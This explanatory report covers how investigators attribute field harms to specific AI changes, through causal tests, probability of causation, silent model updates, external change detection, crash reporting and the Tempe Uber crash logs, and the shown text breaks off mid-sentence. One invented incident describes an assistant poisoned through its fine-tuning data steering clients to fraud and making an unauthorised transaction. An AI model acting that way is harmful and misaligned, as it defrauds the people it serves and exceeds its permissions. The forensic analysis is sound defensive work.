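# How Investigators Establish That a Specific AI Change Caused Harm in the Field

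## What must be shown to blame an AI change for a harm?

Developers keep changing AI systems after release. They retrain models, rewrite the instructions that steer them, adjust safety filters and send new software to cars already on the road. An AI change is any alteration of this kind that can affect how a deployed system behaves. When someone gets hurt soon after a change, a regulator, a court or the injured person may suspect that the change caused the harm, rather than the product as a whole or bad luck. Testing that suspicion takes methods from epidemiology, accident investigation and injury law, and it is hard mainly because the developer usually holds the best evidence.

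Take an invented case. On Monday a carmaker sends an over-the-air update (software that reaches the car remotely, without a workshop visit) to its driver-assistance system. On Tuesday injuries involving its cars rise, and among the injured is a cyclist whom one of the cars struck at a junction. The timing is suggestive, but to blame the update the cyclist's lawyer would still have to show four things:

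1. A change occurred at a known time. Monday's announcement may not be enough, because the carmaker could have altered something else that week and told nobody.
2. The harmed person met the changed version. Cars install updates at different hours, and a car still running last week's software cannot have struck anyone because of the new one.
3. Harm, or the behaviour that leads to harm, shifted with the change. If Tuesday brought the first ice of winter, injuries would have risen on the old software too.
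4. The changed part acted in this incident. Perhaps the update altered lane-keeping, and the driver was steering by hand.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. An update may make the fleet more dangerous but have played no part in the harm to the cyclist, because the driver had switched the system off. Investigators may also find in a car's log that the new code issued a fatal command, even though the fleet's injury rate has barely changed, since one crash has little effect on a rate measured over millions of miles.

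### What can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to AI models that companies offer over the internet into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a developer can alter by further training or by compressing the model. The system layer holds what surrounds the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that users do not normally see), safety classifiers, the documents a system retrieves, its access to tools, and the routing rules that decide which model answers a request. The surface layer covers differences between, for example, a company's chatbot and its programming interface, including a mid-conversation switch of model. The scheme leaves out some changes to vehicles, such as a new or removed sensor or new braking software.

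Abraham and Bucknall find that governance rules mostly apply to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. A developer can therefore change what users encounter and still truthfully say that the model is the same. They call a change in behaviour a silent update when the public cannot tie it to a named version and date. Before investigating any other question about cause, an outsider then has to work out which version was running.

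### The but-for test, and but for what

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the change, which is called the but-for test. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) treats this as a counterfactual question, meaning a question about what would have happened if a past event had not occurred. Nobody can observe the answer directly. For example, if a car was running new software when it crashed, investigators cannot observe the same drive with the old software.

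The question is also vague until someone specifies the alternative. Dawid and colleagues imagine a woman, Ann, who takes two aspirins for a headache. If she hadn't, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. For an AI change, the natural alternative is the previous version, with everything else left as it was. This comparison is narrower than the one many lawsuits need. A user might have avoided harm if there had been no chatbot, but the latest version may have made no difference because the previous one would have given the same answers. Blaming the product and blaming the change are therefore different claims, and good evidence for one can fail to support the other.

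A change need not be the only cause of a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) observes that harms involving AI typically arise from human behaviour, system failure and weak oversight together. Each of these may pass the but-for test. The test fails, however, when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose the carmaker altered both the steering software and the map on Monday, and either alteration alone would have sent the car into the cyclist's lane at that moment. The collision would still have happened without either one of them, so neither passes the but-for test. For such cases lawyers use a refinement called the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the harm. Both alterations pass this test. *AUDITA* (2026), a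 proposal for auditing groups of autonomous AI agents, adopts NESS as its legal standard.

### Can it cause harm, and did it here?

American courts distinguish general causation from specific causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a guide for judges, describes general causation as the question of whether an agent is "capable of causing disease" and specific causation as the question of whether it did so in a particular individual. In its example, Doll and Hill found in the 1950s that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This is strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but it does not show whether smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. For an AI change, general causation means that the change can cause, or on average did cause, a kind of harm, and specific causation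 means that it caused the particular harm being investigated.

A claimant generally needs both. Law firm Faegre Drinker's review *Significant Drug Device Developments of 2025* (2025) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reaffirmed this in two toxic-injury suits against BP. An entry in an incident database establishes neither. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that one leading database accepts any "alleged" harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated. That rule is sensible for collecting reports, but meeting it doesn't show that the AI system caused the harm.

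Proving the two halves does not always require statistics. Green and colleagues point out that a court may need no population study where the mechanism is well understood or the harm follows closely on the cause, as is often true of traumatic injury. A car crash can be such a case. If a log shows that the new software commanded acceleration towards a cyclist in plain view, comparing injury rates adds little. Suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot looks much more like a disease case. Many factors influence suicide, so causation has to be decided case by case, as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* remarks of the current lawsuits. Group comparisons matter more in such cases.

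### From a rate to a probability

A group comparison starts with exposure, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Suppose the carmaker's fleet drove 100 million miles on the old software with 20 injuries, and 50 million miles on the new software with 30. The count rose by half, but the rate rose from 0.2 to 0.6 injuries per million miles. The rate ratio (RR), the rate with the change divided by the rate without it, is therefore 3.

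From this ratio one can estimate the probability of causation, the chance that an injury which occurred under the new software would not have occurred under the old. At the old rate, 50 million miles would have produced 10 injuries. There were 30. The excess is 20 out of 30, or in general

probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR,

which for RR = 3 gives 0.67. The measure has an established practical use: Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*, describe how Korea has calculated it since 2005 for workers who claim compensation.

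The arithmetic is simple, but it rests on assumptions, the most obvious being that nothing else explains the difference in rates. A confounder is something else that differs between the compared groups or periods and could account for the harm, like the ice on Tuesday. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, states the requirement precisely as exchangeability between the two groups. Here that means that if the cars on the new software had kept the old, they would have had injuries at the same rate as the cars that did keep it. Drivers who install updates immediately may well differ from those who delay, and when crash rates are compared before and after an update, weather, season and traffic may also have changed.

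Even with no confounding, the formula gives an exact value only if the change never prevents a harm that would have occurred without it. Software updates often break this condition because they fix some faults and introduce others. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example of how far off the formula can then be. A population is split into two equal groups. Exposure raises the risk of harm from 10% to 40% in one group and cuts it from 80% to 10% in the other. The overall risk falls from 45% to 25%, an RR of 5/9, so the exposure looks beneficial. Yet at least 60% of the harms among exposed people would not have happened without it. A developer who shows that an update made a system safer on average has therefore not shown that the update didn't cause a particular injury.

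When a change can prevent harm as well as cause it, 1 − 1/RR is a lower bound on the probability that the change caused a particular harm. Dawid and colleagues illustrate this with a trial in which 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% without. If Ann took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin was responsible is between 0.6 and 1, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range. Their formula for the upper limit also implies that it is practically always 1 for rare harms, such as crashes per trip. With the carmaker's RR of 3, the probability is therefore between 0.67 and 1, provided there is no confounding.

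The injured person must also resemble the people whose data produced the average. Green and colleagues quote an illustration in which a relative risk (the epidemiologist's term for this kind of ratio) of 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The formula gives a probability of 0.8 for the first group and 0.09 for the second. An update that fails only in low sun at junctions would produce this pattern, and the ratio that matters for the cyclist is the one for those conditions.

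Two further conditions from the same guide matter mostly for slow harms. The exposure must not merely have hastened a harm that would have happened anyway, and it must not interact with another cause. Smoking multiplies lung cancer risk by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but the two together multiply it by 50 to 60, so neither figure alone applies to a person exposed to both. A chatbot's effect on a user already in crisis may involve a similar interaction, but an average over all users would not show it.

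### Why courts look for a doubling

Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is usually taken to mean a probability above 50%. The formula gives a probability above 50% when RR is above 2, so some American courts have made a doubling of the risk the threshold for specific causation. Zhang and colleagues cite one of them, the federal court that heard the silicone breast implant litigation in California in 2004.

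Other courts reject the threshold, and the mathematics supports them. An RR above 2 implies a probability of causation above one half if there is no confounding and the person is typical, but an RR below 2 does not imply a probability below one half, because the formula may give only a minimum. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, concludes that a ratio below 2 cannot by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not. One New Jersey federal court, quoted by Green and colleagues, declined to treat a relative risk of 2 as a "password" and preferred to weigh the figure with everything else in the case. In Britain, the Supreme Court judges in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* expressed differing views on the doubling test but did not reject it as law, according to Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*.

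Evidence about the individual can also change the threshold. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genetics accounts for half of ordinary cases. If tests rule out genetics for one patient, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough. The same reasoning applies to vehicles. If half of ordinary injuries happen while the driver is steering by hand, a log showing that the system was steering rules out half of the competing explanations.

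Some caution about small ratios is still reasonable, because several of the epidemiologists whom Green and colleagues cite warn that a relative risk below or near 2 in an observational study may reflect only bias. But that is a doubt about general causation, and a fixed cut-off expresses it crudely. A strict cut-off also has odd results. A developer might owe nothing for any injury if its update had an RR of 1.9 (probability 0.47), but be liable for every injury, including those that would have happened anyway, if the RR were 2.1 (0.52).

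### What an investigator can reach

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, chooses which highway crashes to investigate, determines their probable cause and issues safety recommendations. It cannot compel anyone to follow them.

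What such bodies can conclude depends heavily on what they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels. An investigator with white-box access has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer built the model. This is normally the developer, who can compare the weights with an earlier copy or trace a behaviour to particular training examples. An investigator with grey-box access has deployment records, such as logs, prompts, retrieved documents and traces of the system's actions, but not the model. A company that runs its service on someone else's model typically has this level of access, and it can reconstruct the sequence of events and replay inputs against the parts it controls. An investigator with black-box access has only inputs, outputs and their timing. An outside regulator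 often starts at this level, where it can show that a system behaves harmfully but can rarely say which part is at fault.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented incident investigated by three parties. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider links the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, a finding the paper rates as high confidence. The firm establishes that a suspect document in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its policy checks ran as configured, which the paper rates as medium confidence. The regulator shows systematic harmful behaviour by testing a substitute model, but the paper rates this finding as low confidence because the regulator cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in what went into it.

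These grades are a rule of thumb. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the scheme across a body of real investigations, and that even the internal techniques give indications of cause rather than automatic proof. In practice, investigators also have only partial access. A regulator who happened to record a system's answers before and after a change may be better placed to show a shift in behaviour than a firm whose logs began a week too late to capture the earlier behaviour.

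Still, injured people generally have trouble getting the evidence they need. The most durable evidence, the weights and training data, usually stays with the provider, and the exact text and context that the model processed at the moment of harm may be lost once the request ends unless someone was already logging it. Some laws let a court presume part of the case when the claimant cannot get the evidence. In the invented incident, the regulator preserves what it can, transcripts and reported version numbers, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

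## Which version was running, and when did it change?

A version number in a transcript or crash report helps an investigator only if it refers to one snapshot (a fixed, identifiable version of the model), and often it doesn't. Providers sell access to a model under a product name, and the customer's software sends its requests to that name. The name is usually an alias for whichever snapshot the provider chooses, and the provider can substitute a new one without any action by the customer.

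DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, began offering a model under the name deepseek-chat in May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall went through its release notes and found ten successive releases under that name in nineteen months. A lawyer who queried deepseek-chat a year after a client's conversation would almost certainly be testing a different model.

Some providers also offer dated snapshots, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which should stay fixed, but the filters and serving software around the model can still change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined a code that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. They sent one prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names, with the same settings each time, and collected 69,600 codes between March and May 2026. The name with the fewest different codes,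 a dated snapshot, returned 37, and the generic name gpt-4.1 returned 223. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, so much of this variety may come from different machines and have no noticeable effect on the answers. The code therefore can't be used to identify a version, and a new code doesn't show that the model itself changed.

In December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States intervened. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the fault.

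### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how well the public can follow such changes. Its 29 questions include whether a customer can pin an exact version and whether the changelog describes changes in behaviour. One rater scored nine companies that offer their own models through a programming interface (API), using only public documents and ordinary API access. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

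| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A public map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to link a response to the evaluation of the version that gave it | 0 of 9 |

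The zero in the last row matters most for an investigation. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. Nothing public connects those results to that snapshot. Anthropic came closest by stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. But a customer still has to take the company's word that the same snapshot, with the same filters, is handling their requests.

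People who use a chatbot app know even less. Seven of the nine companies run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using at a given time. A user who is harmed therefore can't report the exact version.

The totals are uncertain because one person assigned the scores. A second author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples, but a zero means only that they found no public evidence. A company may still keep exact internal records that a court could order it to produce.

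The gap is also technically avoidable. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash. This code is calculated from the deployment's files, so any change to them produces a different code. Abraham and Bucknall also propose fixed triggers for disclosure, which are part of the question of what records developers should keep.

### Detecting a change from outside

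When a provider publishes no date for a change, an outsider can try to find one by testing. The procedure is simple in outline:

1. Write a fixed set of probes, and keep the wording and settings identical every time.
2. Send each probe many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single different answer is weak evidence.
3. Repeat the whole exercise later.
4. Assume that nothing has changed (the null hypothesis), and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This frequency is the p-value.

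Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot the same request for dangerous medical advice 100 times in March, and it refuses 90 times. In May it refuses 70 times out of 100. If nothing changed, the best estimate of the refusal rate is the combined one, 160 out of 200, or 0.8. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such samples typically varies by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.057.

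The observed difference is 0.20, so z = 0.20 / 0.057 ≈ 3.5. Chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 2,500 comparisons. The auditor can reasonably conclude that something changed between March and May.

Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. A fall from 90 refusals to 85 gives a z of about 1.1, and the auditor would need about 340 runs on each date for the same five-point gap to reach the conventional threshold of 1.96. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed. Frequent testing, on the other hand, produces false alarms. An auditor who compares answers every hour makes 8,760 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5% threshold about 440 of them would indicate a change even if none had occurred.

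Counting refusals also ignores most of the content of a model's answers. Several newer methods compare output distributions more fully and differ mainly in what the provider must supply.

**Model equality testing**, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed, needs only the text of the answers. Investigators collect answers to the same prompts on two occasions and measure how far the two sets differ. The version tested below used 25 prompts with answers of 50 tokens (words or fragments of words).

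**Log-probability tracking** needs more access. Before a model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. The numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them for each token before and after, and takes the mean absolute difference:

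S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|.

It then shuffles all the samples into two random groups many times and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the value for the original groups.

**Token-efficient detection** again needs only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The model should then always output its top-ranked token, but for some prompts two tokens practically tie and the answer alternates between them. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, leaving only one answer. The method first searches for such prompts, then checks five of them three times each. If a prompt used to give two answers equally often, an unchanged model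 would give three identical answers by chance one time in four. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

To measure sensitivity, both teams made small, known alterations to open models and checked how well each method distinguished altered copies from unaltered ones. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates a random altered copy as more changed than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

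| Method | What it needs | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text of answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Token-efficient detection | Text at temperature zero, after a search for tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the later experiment, which used more models and a wider range of alterations, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In that experiment, model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, model equality testing reliably detected the change only once half of them were gone, whereas log-probability tracking detected it when about one in a thousand were gone.

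The most sensitive method is also the easiest for a provider to block. The first team found that only 23% of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) The second study found tied prompts at about three quarters of its 131 endpoints. Contracts can also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

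### What a detected change leaves open

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, and they still found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

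The token-efficient method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these, showing that Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when the model has not changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check and accumulates evidence over successive checks. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, another hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but a lawyer would have been wrong to conclude from it that Parasail was running a new model version.

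Detection therefore gives investigators little more than a date. Like other black-box testing, it cannot identify which component changed or why. It also can't show that anyone was harmed, or even that the new answers are more dangerous, because a model's reply to the letter "x" has no obvious bearing on how it responds to a suicidal user. Probes about the suspected harm are more informative. An audit of ChatGPT, covered in a later section, found that one such measure reversed within two months. With either kind of probe, someone has to start sampling before the change, because outsiders can no longer query a version once its provider has retired it.

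### Software versions in crash reports

Carmakers number their software releases, and a Tesla driver can read the installed version on the car's screen. But outsiders don't know which version was running in each crash across a whole fleet.

In the United States, the main public source is NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting, first issued in 2021. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must stay attentive. The current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that the amendment kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some reporting duties.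 In 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the data collection for another three years.

A company must report a serious crash on a public road within five days of learning of it if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash is serious if someone died or was taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle collided with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle was towed, and less serious crashes go into monthly reports.

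The report form has a field for the "Automation Feature Version", which an investigator of an update needs. But companies may claim confidentiality for this field, the crash narrative, and the field recording whether the car was within the conditions for which its maker designed the system. If they do, the public data show a redaction notice instead.

The Washington Post sued to obtain these details for Tesla crashes. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, the newspaper's lawyers argued that version numbers are not confidential because drivers can see them in their own cars. Tesla replied that owners share this information with the company expecting it to stay private. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in 2026 a federal judge accepted that hardware and software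 versions and crash narratives were confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. The judge was not persuaded that releasing the data on operating conditions would cause such harm.

The newspaper's argument is right about individual cars, and an injured driver would do well to photograph the screen before the next update arrives. But without the redacted field, outside researchers can't tell which of a fleet's crashes happened on the old software and which on the new, so they can't calculate a rate ratio for the update.

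The reports can also be late or missing, because the duty to report starts only when a company learns of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when NTSB investigators called. A company may also be slow to file. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of numerous Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

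### The Tesla low-visibility investigation

NHTSA can read the redacted fields, but even it may not know which cars received an update and when. In October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA suspected that FSD failed to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view, and so failed to warn drivers properly.

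Tesla started to drop radar in mid-2021 and sent its cars software meant to detect degraded visibility. On 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA, it began developing an update to that software. In March 2026, seventeen months after opening a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA closed it and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

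By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weak but-for claim, because an update that may have affected a crash would not necessarily have prevented it, and NHTSA's summary doesn't explain how Tesla reached its conclusion. FSD may also have contributed to the other six crashes through a fault that the update didn't fix. The count of nine may itself be too low. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD active, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

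NHTSA's next letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), went to Tesla on 2 July with a deadline of 12 August. For each crash in reduced visibility with FSD active, the agency asks for the FSD version, the firmware and whether the car had either of two named updates. It also asks for the version numbers and deployment dates of the releases that contained one of these updates, a new way of processing camera data that Tesla had said would eliminate the effect of glare. For every relevant modification, Tesla must state the crash reduction it expected and the reduction it found. The agency also asks about a 2024 change that could have made matters worse, in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

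The public may not see much of the reply. In December 2025, earlier in the same investigation, Tesla asked to keep marked parts of its answers about 22 reported incidents confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

In the letter, NHTSA also requests Tesla's mileage for each month since July 2024, which it needs to turn crash counts into rates. But it asks for totals by driving mode and car model, not by software version. If an update reaches the fleet over several weeks, these totals can't separate the miles cars drove with the update from the miles they drove without it. To do that, NHTSA would also need the date each car installed the update.

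## What can crash recorders and vehicle logs prove?

Mileage and version dates help show whether an update made a fleet more dangerous. To show that the update harmed one cyclist, an investigator also has to know what the car did in the seconds before the collision. That evidence may be in an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash, or in the separate recorder that some countries require for automated driving. It may also be in the fleet log, which is whatever data the car stores for its maker or sends to it during normal use.

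### What an event data recorder stores

An event data recorder is usually part of the module that controls the airbags. While the car is moving, the module keeps the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory, replacing the oldest as new ones arrive. In a crash, it copies the stored readings into permanent memory.

In the United States, the regulation 49 CFR Part 563 standardises the data in crash recorders. For the seconds before the crash, the recorder must store the car's speed, how far the driver pressed the accelerator, and whether the brake was on. For the crash itself, it must store the change in speed, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the front airbags fired. Some cars also record steering and stability control.

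The recorder saves an event if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. This threshold suits collisions between cars but not collisions with people. Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 40 mph hits a cyclist who weighs 80 kg with the bicycle. If the two then move together, the impact slows the car by about

40 × 80 / 2,080 ≈ 1.5 mph,

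which is far below the threshold. The recorder may therefore save nothing at all about the crash that injured the cyclist.

Investigators read a recorder by connecting a tool to the car's diagnostic port, or directly to the module if the car has lost power. Carmakers must ensure that such a tool is commercially available. Fleet logs are harder for outsiders to read because the maker chooses the format. In February 2026, during another NHTSA investigation, Tesla (2026) asked for extra time to supply recorder, internal network and video files because it first had to convert them into a readable format. NHTSA gave it until 9 March.

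Part 563 does not require crash recorders to store the data most relevant to investigating a software change: whether driver assistance was on, what its sensors detected, what it decided, and which build (software version) it was running. It also doesn't require the date, only a count of how many times someone had switched on the ignition, so the required data alone can't show whether a crash came before or after an update. If the data show that the car sped up while nobody was pressing the accelerator, that suggests software was in control but doesn't explain why it accelerated.

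### From 5 seconds to 20

The original US rule, from 2006, required 5 seconds of data before a crash, with two readings per second. NHTSA later found that 5 seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes where cars collide at junctions or leave the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds and ten readings per second, or about 200 readings of each variable instead of 10. A car at 45 mph travels about 10 metres between readings under the old standard and 2 metres under the new one.

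Carmakers were supposed to comply from September 2027. After industry petitions, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced that deadline with a gradual one:

| Vehicles built from | Share of a maker's recorder-equipped vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | 25% |
| 1 September 2029 | 50% |
| 1 September 2030 | 75% |
| 1 September 2031 | 100% |

Small-volume manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033. The industry argued that a recorder needs more permanent memory and more backup power to save 20 seconds of data when a crash cuts the electricity. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory. NHTSA agreed with the industry on timing and estimated that the delay would save the industry $36 million to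 $90 million.

Part 563 applies only to vehicles that have a recorder and does not require anyone to install one. This matters little in practice, since the campaign group cited an estimate that over 99% of vehicles already have one. But even after 2031, a recorder that meets the rule may hold no data about automated driving. A group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for recorders that distinguish human from machine operation, but the 2026 rule changed only the timetable and the progress reports that carmakers must file.

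### Recorders for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, goes further. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, and it requires a "data storage system for automated driving" alongside the ordinary recorder. This system makes an entry when automated driving starts or stops, when the driver is prompted to take over, when an emergency manoeuvre begins or ends, and when a collision is detected or a severe failure occurs. Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and, where relevant, the reason, such as the driver turning the wheel. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version present at the time.

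This shows who was driving and on which software version, two of the questions that Part 563 leaves open. It does not explain the software's decision, because the entries don't record what the sensors detected. The regulation also sets no minimum time for keeping every entry. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, and the maker has to document the memory's capacity.

China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, began to apply to new models in January 2026 and covers cars that can drive themselves in at least some conditions. It too requires dated entries for events such as activation and requests to take over. For a collision, it also requires continuous data, including the car's motion, the state of the automated system and information about the surroundings. An investigator in China may therefore be able to see some of what the software detected without the maker's own log,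 which a European investigator would need.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much a full developer log can reveal. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car struck and killed her. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), takes the following sequence from Uber's log.

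| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
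| 1.5 | 44.0 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; steering around is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.4 | Bicycle | The delay ends; a warning sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but the software failed to predict her movement. The NTSB traced this failure to the software's design. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it treated someone walking steadily across the road as a new, motionless object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

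Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because its system was prone to false alarms and could have braked hard for no reason. When the system detected an emergency, it waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the hardest braking it allowed could still prevent the collision then, it braked that hard. If not, it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually.

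The Volvo also had a factory system that could brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other.

An ordinary event data recorder would have revealed very little of this. Even if the impact had triggered it, it would have shown a car travelling at about 44 mph with no braking until after the collision, and an inattentive human driver could have left the same record. The developer's log is much better evidence for specific causation because it shows that the system was driving, that it misjudged this pedestrian and how the misjudgement delayed its response.

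### Replaying the crash with one thing changed

Investigators can't settle the but-for test from the log alone. They can supplement the log with counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a recorded incident with one element changed. The NTSB report describes two such replays.

Volvo simulated the crash with the car's factory braking system switched on. Nobody could know how Herzberg would have moved if the car had arrived more slowly, so Volvo tried 20 variations of her movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a revised version of its own software. The revised software classified her correctly from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before that moment.

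Both results suggest that she would probably have lived if the car's software had been different. But they rest on several assumptions:

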